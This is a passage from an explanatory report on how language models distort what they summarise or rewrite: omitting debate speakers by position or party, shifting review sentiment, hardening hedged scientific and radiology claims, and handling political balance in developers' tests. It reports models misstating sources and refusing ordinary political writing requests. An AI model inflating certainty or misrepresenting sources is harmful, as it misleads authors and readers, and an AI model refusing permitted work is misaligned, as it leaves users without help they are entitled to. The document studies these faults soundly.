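| Gemma 3 4B | 0.09 / 0.06 / 0.11 | 0.10 / 0.09 / 0.09 |

With the one-step method, the two Claude models represented the first speaker best, while Phi-4 and Gemma favoured the last. All five models summarised the same debates, so the whole pattern can't be explained by first speakers saying more important things. The hierarchical method made the scores more even for every model, but partly by representing the first speaker less well. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the first speaker's score fell by 0.09, while the middle speaker's rose by only about 0.03.

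Telling the models to give equal attention to all speakers did not reduce the effect of speaking order. For GPT-5, the instruction lowered the scores throughout the debate, from 0.42 to 0.28 for a speaker in the middle.

Differences between parties came mainly from omission. Summaries by the Claude models included more of what left-of-centre speakers had said than of what others had. Phi-4 showed a similar lean, but only with the hierarchical method, because its one-step summaries left out too many speakers of every party for a difference to show. The evidence that misstatement played little part is weaker. Cunningham and colleagues gave a perfect accuracy score to any speaker a summary left out, because it had attributed nothing false to them, so a party that a model often omitted would look accurately reported.

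Order does not affect every kind of summary. The consultation study found no consistent effect in lists of up to 1,000 comments, and *When Bigger Isn't Better* found none from reordering news articles. This may be because, if a model overlooks a comment in the middle of a long list, someone else has probably made the same point. In a summary of what named speakers said, another person's comment can't replace the missing one.

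### Summaries that change the sentiment

A single text can also contain opposing opinions, as when a product review mixes praise with complaints. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) had six models summarise 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. GPT-4o-mini labelled each source and each summary as positive, negative or neutral. The labels differed in 26.42% of cases on average, from 14.5% for Llama 3 8B on reviews to 45.9% for Qwen3 4B on interviews.

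Most of these changes were to or from neutral. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, covered four of the models. In that version, the most common change in reviews was from positive to neutral. In interviews it was from negative to neutral, but changes from neutral to negative were nearly as common. At most 4% of any model's summaries went from positive to negative or the reverse.

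Some of the changes may be labelling errors. In a check on 500 reviews, GPT-4o-mini's labels matched the customers' star ratings 92% of the time. If it mislabelled 8% of reviews and, independently, 8% of summaries, about 15% of pairs would appear to change even if no summary had altered the sentiment. That is close to the measured rate for three of the models on reviews. The true labelling error rate may be lower than 8%, because customers' stars don't always match their words.

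A good summary can also get a different sentiment label from the original review. In the paper's example, a customer likes a tablet's apps and price but is returning it because of its storage, battery and speakers. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and the summary negative, yet the summary conveys the customer's verdict well.

Alessa and colleagues also found that 10.12% of summaries favoured the beginning of the source, meaning their content was clearly closer to its first third than to its middle third. The measure ignores the final third, and people often begin with their main point. When a peer reviewer objected that the study had no human summaries for comparison, they agreed that it could not show whether models do better or worse than people.

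To see whether a change in sentiment affects decisions, the researchers showed 70 people either original reviews or summaries of them. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, an article about the research, reports that people said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary and 52% after reading the original. This is a difference of 32 percentage points, or about 62% in relative terms, though both the article and the paper's abstract describe it as "32% more likely".

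The researchers chose extreme cases in which a neutral or negative review became a positive summary. In the earlier version's results, only about 4% of review summaries changed this way. The experiment shows that such a change can strongly affect readers, but an ordinary summary would probably have a much smaller effect. It might even discourage a purchase, because models toned down praise more often than they added it.

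### Larger models are not always fairer

*When Bigger Isn't Better* compared how 13 open models from three families summarised sets of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles about the same event. It scored the summaries on five measures, including proportional and equal fairness. The smallest models generally did worse than larger ones, but a medium-sized model did best overall in each family: Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B (the number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values adjusted during training). No family did well on all five measures.

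The ranking is somewhat uncertain. The researchers judged overall performance partly by the area each model covered on a chart of the five measures, and that area depends on how the chart arranges and scales them. A classifier also had to label single sentences as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning, which is often unclear without context. By its labels, the models gave too little space to centrist views and too much to partisan ones, so summaries can underrepresent moderate opinions too.

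The consultation study had similar results. Larger Qwen3 models mostly wrote better summaries, but the gap for unusual opinions was nearly the same in all 18 models. Neither study included the strongest models of late 2026.

### Counting opinions before writing

*REFER* (Huang, Fayek and Zhang, 2025) tests a prompt that asks the model how many of the reviews are positive and how many are negative, then requests a summary that reflects those numbers. The test used 900 sets of eight product reviews and 900 sets of 30 political tweets. Some sets were evenly split and others were split 75 to 25.

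The table shows the effect of adding the counting step to a prompt that already told the model to think step by step. The score measures the mismatch between the opinions in the summary and those in the sources, so lower is better.

| Model | Reviews: without / with counting | Tweets: without / with counting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34.8 / 30.7 | 36.2 / 36.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 30.2 / 25.9 | 32.6 / 30.1 |
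| Llama 3.1 70B | 27.0 / 28.0 | 38.4 / 33.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.5 / 30.0 | 37.2 / 37.8 |

Asking models to count the opinions before summarizing them helped in some cases, but most of the mismatch remained. It made the smallest model worse on both tasks, and in one example that model skipped the count and went straight to the summary. Giving models the true counts worked better. An author with a few dozen comments can tally them by hand and put the totals in the prompt, but this is less practical with thousands.

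General instructions to be fair are less reliable. *When Bigger Isn't Better* tested four such prompts. A detailed list of steps improved fairness most consistently, but the fairness prompts also led all three model families to mention fewer of the people and organisations in the articles. Alessa and colleagues tested 18 remedies and found none that worked in every case. Having Llama 3 8B summarise the beginning, middle and end of each review separately raised its coverage of the text from 0.843 to 0.910 on a similarity scale, but also raised the share of summaries that favoured the beginning from 7.0% to 15.1%.

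A more radical approach is to work out the balance of opinion before a model writes the summary. In *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) tested this on film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, where critics openly disagreed about some aspect of roughly 40% of the films. A model recorded each critic's opinion of seven aspects, such as the plot and the pacing. A formula then found the overall set of verdicts that conflicted least with the critics' opinions, and a model put the result into words. Smaller models handled disagreement much more consistently with this step, though GPT-5 and Qwen-14B could handle it well without it.

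The choice of formula can determine how much weight the minority gets. Suppose 90 critics like the plot and 10 dislike it. If the formula adds up the disagreements, "good" conflicts with 10 critics and "bad" with 90, so the formula picks "good" and drops the minority view before the writing starts. If the formula counts only the largest disagreement with any single critic, the two verdicts tie. Aghaebe and colleagues average tied verdicts, which would make the plot "mixed" and give 10 critics as much weight as 90.

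## Rewrites that turn "may" into "is"

Unlike a summary, a paraphrase can keep every claim in the original, but models often still change how sure a claim sounds. In one of the findings that Belem and colleagues gave to models, the happiness of having a child "may be strongest when the event is first experienced". Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's paraphrase says it "is strongest during the first experience". The paraphrase covers the same people and the same event, but an author who relies on it will credit the original researchers with a finding they only suggested.

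### Counting firmer and weaker rewrites

Certainty distortion is a change in how certain a claim sounds when the rewrite should have kept its meaning. If c is the certainty of a text on a scale from 0 to 1, the change in one rewrite is:

δ = c(rewrite) − c(original)

A positive δ is an upward shift and a negative δ is a downward shift. For a whole set of texts, the distortion rate is the share of rewrites in which δ is not zero:

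distortion = (upward shifts + downward shifts) / all rewrites

Suppose a model rewrites ten sentences, making three firmer and one weaker. The distortion rate is 40%, and shifts toward firmer claims outnumber shifts toward weaker ones three to one. The rate doesn't account for the size of each shift, so replacing "may" with "probably does" counts as much as replacing it with "does".

Nobody can measure c directly, so a judge model, GPT-5.4 mini, rates which of the two texts sounds more certain. It uses a five-point scale, where each end means that one of the texts sounds clearly more certain. Any rating except the midpoint counts as a shift.

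Belem and colleagues tested five models on four tasks. Two tasks used 397 single-sentence findings from research papers in fields such as biology and psychology. The models paraphrased each finding and, separately, rewrote it in the role of a *New York Times* journalist. The other two tasks used 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports at a Boston hospital. A classifier had rated half the sentences as uncertain and half as certain. The models paraphrased each sentence and, separately, simplified it for a patient.

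### Results for five models

The first four columns of figures give the distortion rate for each task. The last two give the number of upward shifts for every downward one.

| Model | Science: paraphrase | Science: news | X-ray: paraphrase | X-ray: simplify | Up per down, science | Up per down, X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
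| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. On the scientific findings, GPT-5.4 nano and Llama raised and lowered certainty about equally often. On the X-ray sentences, GPT-5.4 nano had the strongest tendency to raise certainty, while Llama lowered it more often than it raised it.

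Much of the tendency to strengthen scientific claims comes from the news task. Averaged over the five models, plain paraphrasing made 26.7% of findings stronger and 23.9% weaker, while news rewriting made 39.7% stronger and 24.6% weaker. In the news task, Claude and Gemini often used phrases typical of science journalism, such as "Scientists have discovered", where the original had only "provide evidence".

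The wording of the prompts may explain some of the differences between tasks. For scientific findings, the paraphrasing prompt required models to avoid copying phrases from the original, so a model that followed it had to reword "may suggest". The prompt for paraphrasing X-ray sentences had no such rule, and the one for simplifying them required models to preserve all clinical information. Belem and colleagues offer another explanation for the lower rates on X-rays: training exposes models to many general scientific claims but gives them no information about an individual patient. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

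The tendency toward firmer claims could also reflect which sentences were chosen, because a heavily hedged sentence has more room to become firmer than weaker. To check this, the researchers compared the least certain quarter of the sentences with the most certain quarter. Four of the five models made 50% to 75% of the least certain scientific findings firmer, but the models weakened only 20% to 50% of the most certain ones.

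Belem and colleagues asked models whether they agreed with each scientific finding and found no meaningful link between the answers and whether the rewrites made the claims stronger or weaker. Agreement with a claim therefore doesn't seem to explain the shift. Other possible causes include habits learned from journalism and training on human preferences that rewards decisive answers, but the study tested neither.

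### Repeated paraphrasing

An author may run the same paragraph through a model several times while revising it. Belem and colleagues simulated this by having each model paraphrase its own output up to five times, and compared every version with the original sentence.

Nearly all the change in the scientific findings came in the first round, but the number of X-ray sentences made more certain kept growing in later rounds. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the X-ray sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Across the models, the share made more certain grew by 13 to 20 percentage points between the first round and the fifth, while the share made less certain hardly changed.

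Each rewrite in a chain can look harmless. In one chain, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and then "are present". The X-ray sentences contained 4.84 hedging expressions per 100 words, compared with 1.54 in the scientific findings, so there was more hedging to remove. That rate partly reflects how the researchers chose the sentences. Most sentences in an ordinary X-ray report are plain descriptions, so the 40% figure does not apply to a whole report.

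An author can limit this accumulation by writing each new version from the original text instead of paraphrasing the last one. The first rewrite would still introduce some shifts.

### Larger models and whole abstracts

The five models were mostly small or cheap versions. Belem and colleagues also ran larger ones on two of the tasks, with these results:

| Model | News: firmer / weaker | X-ray paraphrase: firmer / weaker |
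|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% / 31.0% | 16.2% / 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% / 24.0% | 17.4% / 10.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% / 19.6% | 15.5% / 3.1% |

All three still changed the certainty of many sentences. But when GPT-5.4 wrote as a journalist, it weakened twice as many findings as it strengthened, although it had a strong tendency to strengthen X-ray sentences. Whether a model tends to strengthen or weaken claims in one kind of text therefore doesn't reliably predict what it will do in another.

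Authors also paste in whole documents. The original five models paraphrased 500 research abstracts from 2020 and summarised each in one sentence. The judge matched the claims in each output with those in the abstract, then compared their certainty. Certainty changed in 15% to 25% of the matched claims, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. This imbalance is much larger than for single sentences, but the evidence is weaker because nobody has compared this version of the judge with human raters. A one-sentence summary also leaves little room for hedges.

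### Decoding settings and prompts

Under greedy decoding (temperature 0), where a model always picks the most probable word, distortion rose by 9% to 20%, depending on the model, and most of the additional shifts were upward. This suggests that the distortion does not come from unlucky draws, since greedy decoding should then have reduced it.

Peters and Chin-Yee found that removing randomness made summaries less likely to contain broad claims. The two studies used different models and tasks, so they don't contradict each other, but an author can't assume that a setting that reduces broad claims will also preserve the source's level of certainty.

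Belem and colleagues then added three instructions to the prompts for scientific findings, one after another: preserve the meaning, do not hallucinate, and preserve the degree of certainty. Together they lowered distortion from 50.6% to 40.1% in paraphrasing and from 64.3% to 41.9% in news rewriting.

Only the instruction about certainty came close to removing the tendency to make findings sound firmer. With all three instructions, paraphrasing made 19.4% of findings firmer and 20.7% weaker. The two errors were about equally common, but together they still affected about four in ten findings. Belem and colleagues suggest having a second model compare each rewrite with its source and reject those that change the certainty, though they did not test this. For a short text, an author can check by hand that every "may" and "suggests" in the original has a counterpart in the rewrite.

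### How reliable the judge is

The judge matched the human consensus more closely than a typical rater did, but the raters agreed so weakly with each other that the judge's ratings are more useful averaged across pairs than for any single pair.

The high rates depend heavily on counting slight differences. When Belem and colleagues counted only pairs in which one text sounded clearly more certain, the distortion rate in news rewriting fell from 44–75% to 4.3–15.6%. These larger shifts, like the small ones, still tended toward greater certainty. Four of the five models made more findings clearly firmer than clearly weaker, with ratios of 1.4 to 1.8.

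The judge also sometimes sees a change in certainty where there is none. In an early test, the researchers gave it 100 pairs designed to sound equally certain, and it marked nine rewrites as firmer and four as weaker. This error is about as large as the lowest rate in the main results, GPT-5.4 nano's 12.5% for simplifying X-ray sentences, and it is likewise skewed toward firmer wording. It is far too small to explain the results for scientific findings. The test used an earlier prompt, so the final judge's error rate may be different.

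An older classifier, trained on people's ratings of certainty, found shifts less often, in 25% to 36% of the science paraphrases, 29% to 42% of the news rewrites and 3% to 13% of the X-ray rewrites. As with the judge, most models shifted upward more often than downward. But the classifier found almost no downward shifts in Llama's X-ray rewrites, where the judge had found more downward shifts than upward ones.

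Shortening partly explains why models make claims firmer. Dropping a hedge saves words, and shorter rewrites were more likely to sound firmer. But even among news rewrites within one word of the original's length, 45% to 55% of those from several models were firmer than the original.

### Exaggeration by people

On average, 39.7% of the models' news rewrites made claims firmer. This can't be compared directly with the roughly 30% of findings that people inflate on the way to the media, because the two figures measure different things.

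*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) provides some of the evidence on human writers. It compared 462 press releases from British universities with the papers behind them and with 668 news stories. *Expert quotes and exaggeration in health news*, which reviews this work, reports that 33% of the releases exaggerated a causal claim. An example of this error is turning "coffee drinkers have fewer strokes" into "coffee prevents strokes". This changes the finding itself, whereas turning "may prevent" into "prevents" changes only how certain it sounds.

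For a closer comparison, Belem and colleagues ran their judge on journalists' versions of the same 397 findings. It found a shift in either direction in 23.9% of them, compared with 44.3% to 75.3% for the models. The journalists may have had interviews and other context that the models lacked. The researchers had also kept only findings that human raters scored as a close match to the news version, which probably removed some of the journalists' worst distortions. A fair test would give journalists and models the same finding and the same instructions.

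The press-release research also found that 81% of news stories were exaggerated when the release was, while 82% were accurate when the release was accurate. A model that makes a claim sound more certain in an abstract or press release could therefore influence many later texts, even if their writers never use a model.

### Fewer hedges in published abstracts

If authors accept firmer rewrites, hedges should become rarer in published papers. *SciZoom* (Jang, Lee and Choi, 2026) covers 44,946 papers from four machine-learning conferences between 2020 and 2025. In their abstracts, words such as "may", "suggest" and "likely" fell by 22.8% after ChatGPT's release, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. At the average length of 177 words, hedges went from about one in every three abstracts to one in every four.

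Hedges also fell within the two conferences that appear in both periods, by 31.1% at NeurIPS and 20.7% at ICLR, so the changed mix of conferences does not fully explain the decline. Assertive words such as "demonstrate" and "prove" stayed level. Jang and colleagues argue that a change in academic norms would have made these words more common, so a drop in hedges without such a rise suggests that language models are the cause.

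This suggests, but does not prove, that models caused the drop. The researchers did not know which authors had used a model, and they compared two periods without checking whether hedges were already declining before 2022. *"We find that…" changing patterns of epistemic positioning in research writing* found that hedges became 36% to 40% less common between 1960 and 2020 in other fields (education, history, mechanical engineering and physics). That decline took 60 years, so it can't easily account for a drop of 23% within a few years, but it shows that academic writing can lose hedges without models.

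The authors and topics may also have changed. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a human-computer interaction conference, warns that a raw shift in vocabulary reflects changes in who writes as well as in how people write.

A larger study found that the direction of change in hedging varies by field. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (Hubarava and Ineichen, 2026) fitted trends to 638,937 preprint abstracts and tested whether they changed in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. The trend in hedging turned downward in artificial intelligence, statistics and quantitative biology, but upward in medicine. If models simply removed authors' hedges in every field, the trend in medicine should have turned downward too.

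Hubarava and Ineichen also tested false dates for ChatGPT's release, set in earlier years. For several features of style, the trend often bent in the same direction at these dates as at the real one, which suggests that some of the drift began before ChatGPT. The bend was usually largest at the real date, but their published check did not include hedging.

The most direct evidence linking the decline in hedging to language models comes from Sanger and Maurer's *Have Large Language Models "Enhanced" the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026). They examined 149,452 civil-engineering abstracts and flagged those with several words that had suddenly become popular, such as "enhance" and "underscore". They flagged 18.8% of the abstracts from 2025, compared with about 1% or fewer in most years before ChatGPT. The recent fall in hedging was concentrated in the flagged abstracts, with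 a smaller fall in the rest.

Comparing abstracts from the same years rules out some general changes in the field. But the flag is only a guess about who used a model, and it may be biased towards confident prose because it is partly based on the word "demonstrate", which an author who uses it has often chosen over "suggest". Separating the model's influence from the author's would require drafts from before and after a model edited them.

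## Balanced answers to political questions

Developers deliberately train language models to give balanced answers to political questions, test them for balance and publish the scores. By contrast, no developer intends a model to drop "may" from a scientific finding. Whether balance is welcome depends on the task. A voter comparing two health policies wants to hear both sides, but a campaigner who asked for an opinion piece in favour of one may have to remove the opposing points.

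### What developers ask of their models

*Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes how Anthropic wants its model Claude to handle political topics. Claude should not volunteer political opinions, should prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and should present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. If a user asks, it should also make the best case for most viewpoints, in terms that people who hold them would recognise and support.

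Anthropic uses a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that Claude receives before each conversation, to tell the model to follow these aims. In "character training", the company also writes down traits and uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that come closer to them. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. Another is to avoid "rhetoric that could unduly alter people's political views". Anthropic's election update of April 2026 describes the same combination of training and system prompt.

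These goals conflict when someone asks for a persuasive essay, because making the best case for a view requires some rhetoric. Anthropic calls the training experimental and regularly revises the traits, so the current list may differ on this point.

Developers also face political pressure to look neutral. Fortune (2025) reported that an executive order of July 2025 barred US federal agencies from buying AI systems that sacrifice accuracy to "ideological agendas", and that David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic of pushing liberal ideology. Anthropic had been training for even-handedness since early 2024, so its policy can't have originated with the order.

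In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, divides political bias into five faults. The table lists them beside the three measures in Anthropic's test.

| Company | Measure | A model scores worse if it… |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Even-handedness | gives one side shorter or weaker help |
| Anthropic | Opposing perspectives | leaves out the other side |
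| Anthropic | Refusals | declines the request |
| OpenAI | User invalidation | dismisses the user's viewpoint |
| OpenAI | User escalation | amplifies the user's political language |
| OpenAI | Personal political expression | presents political opinions as its own |
| OpenAI | Asymmetric coverage | covers one side of a contested question, unless the user asked for that |
| OpenAI | Political refusals | declines without a valid reason |

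Both companies penalise refusal, so a model can't score well by avoiding political questions. The measures for opposing perspectives, user escalation, personal political expression and asymmetric coverage push answers towards neutrality. Anthropic's even-handedness measure does not, because two strongly partisan essays can pass if they are equally good.

OpenAI's test has about 500 questions, covering 100 topics from five political angles each. On immigration, the neutral question is about the border's role in security and the economy, while the charged conservative one includes the claim that the country is "being invaded". GPT-5 grades each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1. Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 reduced bias by about 30%, a change of only 0.03 or 0.04 from scores that low. Most of the bias appeared in answers to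 charged questions, and charged liberal questions had a larger effect than charged conservative ones.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in ordinary use show signs of political bias. The figure covers all responses, including recipes and code, so it doesn't show how often political answers are biased.

### The paired-prompt test

Anthropic's test consists of 1,350 pairs of requests, covering 150 topics and nine types of task, including persuasive essays, analysis, stories and jokes. The requests in each pair are for the same kind of help, but from opposing sides. In an invented example, one request is for an essay arguing that the state should pay for a new painkiller, and the other is for one arguing that patients should. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges whether the two answers have similar depth, engagement and evidence. It also checks whether they acknowledge the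 other side and whether the model being tested refused.

| Model | Even-handed | Acknowledged the other side | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | Under 31% | Under 9% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | Under 31% | Under 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Anthropic treats the first four as about equally even-handed. The comparison with GPT-5 is not quite fair, because the Claude models had a system prompt with instructions to be balanced and GPT-5 had none. Gemini had none either, but it scored highest.

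The company repeated part of the test with GPT-5 as the judge. GPT-5 and Claude agreed on 92% of pairs, compared with 85% for human raters in a similar exercise. They disagreed most over Llama 4 because, according to the appendix to *Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs that Claude failed, in which one answer only acknowledged that the issue was complex and that people disagreed. An author who asked for an argument would probably side with Claude, since such an answer is hardly more useful than a refusal.

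Newer models score higher on even-handedness. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. The improvement came from the model treating the two sides more equally in jokes and when asked to convince the user of a position. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports a slight gain over Opus 5.

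In October 2026 Anthropic announced an even-handedness score of 99% for its three 5.5 models. The machine-run site The Stochastic Parrot could find no details of the number of prompt pairs or the judge, according to its editorial *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). The site ran 36 pairs of its own mirrored prompts through two of the models, and an outside judge passed 34 to 36 of them. That result is consistent with 99%, but 36 pairs are too few to distinguish 99% from 95%.

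### Caveats in essays that should take a side

Anthropic's opposing-perspectives measure is the share of answers that qualify their argument with words such as "however" and "although", or that set out the opposing view. Anthropic applies it to every task, including requests for persuasive essays. Opus 4.1 scored 46% and Sonnet 4.5 scored 35% (first published as 28%). Both scores are averages over all tasks, so the rate in persuasive essays alone could be quite different.

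Anthropic counts a high score in a model's favour because it believes that a model which argues more persuasively for one side, even subtly, neither respects users' independence nor helps them form their own judgements. Someone who asks for an argument may still be making up their mind, and a caveat reminds them that there is another side. That reminder can be useful because some research agents answer leading questions with one-sided reports.

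An author arguing a case has usually made up their mind, and in a debate or a pair of opposing opinion pieces, someone else will present the other side. If the model adds "however, the trial included only 62 adults" to the painkiller essay, it makes a concession that the author should decide whether to make. Caveats can also strengthen an essay, because a good advocate often raises an objection in order to answer it. The measure counts an objection whether or not the essay answers it.

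OpenAI's rules suit this author better, because under them asymmetric coverage is a fault only if the user did not ask for a one-sided explanation. The same uncompromising essay could therefore lower a model's score on Anthropic's measure but have no faults on OpenAI's.

The score also doesn't show which side gets the caveats. Suppose a model adds a caveat to every essay in favour of state funding and to none of the essays against it. It would score 50%, the same as a model that adds caveats to both essays in half the pairs, although only the first model is biased.

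### More hedging on one side

Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, looked for this kind of imbalance. They asked 11 models to write supporting, opposing and neutral passages on 14 topics in 16 languages, which produced about 74,000 passages. A judge model compared 12,318 pairs of supporting and opposing passages and rated 14.5% of the pairs uneven.

The "against" passages contained more hedging in all 16 languages, by an average of 0.43 points on a five-point scale. The models also refused requests to write against a position 2.86 times as often as requests to write for one. But refusals were rare, and three models accounted for most of them.

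The 14.5% figure depends heavily on the judge. The researchers tried three, which rated between 85.9% and 97.2% of the pairs even-handed, and did not check any of them against human raters. The judges agreed much more about which topics were the problem. The main judge rated 60% to 75% of pairs even-handed on gender, immigration and climate change, compared with more than 82% on every other topic. Uneven pairs favoured the "for" side 11.5 times as often as the "against" side.

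Being "for" meant supporting "environmental policies" on climate change, "defense operations" on the military and "security measures" on crime, so it wasn't always the left-wing position. On the three worst topics, the favoured side is the one the American left would usually take, which fits earlier findings that models tend to lean left.

A possible, less political explanation is the wording of the prompts. One template could produce a request for a report "opposing gender equality", a position few mainstream politicians would endorse. A model that hedges its answer may be reacting to an extreme position rather than favouring one side of an ordinary dispute. The template could also produce a request for a report "supporting climate change", which hardly anyone would want. Anthropic's pairs, such as one about Democratic and Republican healthcare policies, match the two sides more closely.

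### A neutral point that moves with the language

Amayuelas and colleagues used the neutral passages to measure where each model places "neutral" between the two sides. They converted every passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each combination of model, language and topic, they trained a simple classifier to tell the model's own "for" passages from its "against" ones. The classifier placed each neutral passage on a scale from −1 (like the case against) to +1 (like the case for). If a model's neutral passages on immigration scored 0.3 in Thai and −0.1 in English, the Thai passages would be closer than the English ones to the model's own argument for immigration.

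The neutral point varied more between languages than between models on all 14 topics. Of the variation that the researchers could trace to the model, the language or the topic, 62% involved the language and 12% involved the model. The models shared much of the pattern, so switching to another company's model would not remove it. No language leaned the same way on every topic. A language closer to the "for" side on democracy might be closer to the "against" side on crime, so an author has no simple correction to apply.

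Differences between models, languages and topics make up only 12% of the total variation, and language alone makes up about 7% of the total. The other 88% arose between differently worded requests to the same model, in the same language and on the same topic. An author who rewords a request for a neutral summary may therefore change its slant more than one who switches language.

Translation may account for some of the language effect, because a model translated the short phrases in the prompts only once. Swapping one phrase for a synonym in the same language moved the neutral point by 0.163, compared with 0.284 for a change of language. The classifier's scores for single passages correlated with human ratings at only 0.31 to 0.37, though they matched better once averaged by topic.

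Neutrality also depends on the country, so a text in the middle of Swedish politics might not look neutral to an American reader. According to Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), researchers compared about 148,000 texts by six models on 107 Swedish political issues with the parties' positions. They found that most models were usually near the middle of Swedish politics. GPT wrote mostly neutral texts, while Grok deviated significantly on migration, crime and gender.

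### False balance on settled science

Balance becomes a fault when a text presents an established finding and its rejection as equally credible. Anthropic's rules call for several perspectives only where there is no consensus, and OpenAI's penalise one-sided coverage only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist". A model could still treat a settled question as open, especially if the user seems to doubt the science.

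Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, tested this with three small open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. The models gave 135,000 answers about climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. The questions stayed the same, but the user's attitude varied between neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical and strongly sceptical.

A judge model scored all the models near zero for false balance at every level of scepticism. On climate change, Llama became more assertive with sceptics, and its rate of phrases asserting the consensus rose from 0.066 to 0.185. Qwen's rate rose by less, and Mistral's barely changed. A change in phrase counts can reflect a change of style rather than position, so Cheon also had a second judge compare pairs of Llama's answers. It rated the answer to the strong sceptic as more assertive in 63.6% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

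There were exceptions. Llama rebutted vaccine myths slightly less firmly when the user was sceptical, but it rebutted climate myths more firmly. In conversations with five rounds of growing pressure, it stated climate facts less firmly and rebutted myths more firmly. Cheon used few questions for the longer conversations, so the size of that change is uncertain.

These results are evidence against the idea that models give way to any sceptic, but they provide little evidence about Claude or ChatGPT. The three models are old and small, and Cheon did not test whether training for even-handedness causes false balance. The users also asked direct questions, whereas a request for "a balanced article on vaccine safety" would push a model harder to invent a second side.

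*Confirming Our Biases?* (Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, with less reassuring results. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, were asked yes-or-no questions after the user had stated a belief. They tended to adapt their answers to the framing, even on factual topics. Half of the prompts explicitly asked for reasons that supported or challenged the user's view, so the models were partly following instructions. The researchers label any answer that avoids a yes or no as "balanced reasoning", including a refusal. But such an answer would be a mistake on one of their questions, whether gravity makes objects fall.

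An even-handedness score can't show by itself whether a model is biased. On climate change, for example, models gave weaker help to the "against" side than they did on most other topics. That was appropriate if the passages denied that the planet is warming, but it looks more like bias if they objected to the cost of a carbon tax. A model can be both accurate and even-handed by stating firmly what emissions do to the climate and fairly presenting each side's arguments about who should pay to reduce them.

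### Neutrality as a default

The best argument for a neutral default is the number of people it affects. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that about 10% of American conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics on election day. A model with a partisan columnist's opinions would push many people in one direction, often without their noticing, whereas the columnist has rivals and readers who know roughly what to expect. Most users also seem to want information rather than a verdict. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that requests for advice on whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01% of US conversations in a one-week sample.

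An author who wants something other than the default may be able to override it. OpenAI publishes its rules for model behaviour in its Model Spec and describes most of them as guidelines that users and developers can override. Zvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Assume an objective point of view" among the user-level rules, next to one about presenting perspectives from any point on a spectrum of opinion.

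The case against balanced answers starts with the fact that neutrality is hard to define. If the political midpoint changes with the language, the country and the wording of the request, a developer who picks one has made a political choice. Anthropic concedes that there is no agreed definition of political bias. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, a news article, criticises OpenAI for never defining it either and instead targeting behaviours, such as the model acting as if it had opinions. Those behaviours can be measured, but a model can learn to avoid them and still favour one side in its choice of facts.

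A model that seems neutral on voting questions can look very different when it is told to pick a candidate. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Tameez, 2026), from the Princeton research centre CITP, describes an audit in which 160 Americans put election questions to their own ChatGPT accounts shortly before the midterms. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice endorsed a candidate outright. The research studio Convovo instead told two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races and not to hedge. GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in 97% of its answers, and Grok 4.7 named the Republican in 92%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026).

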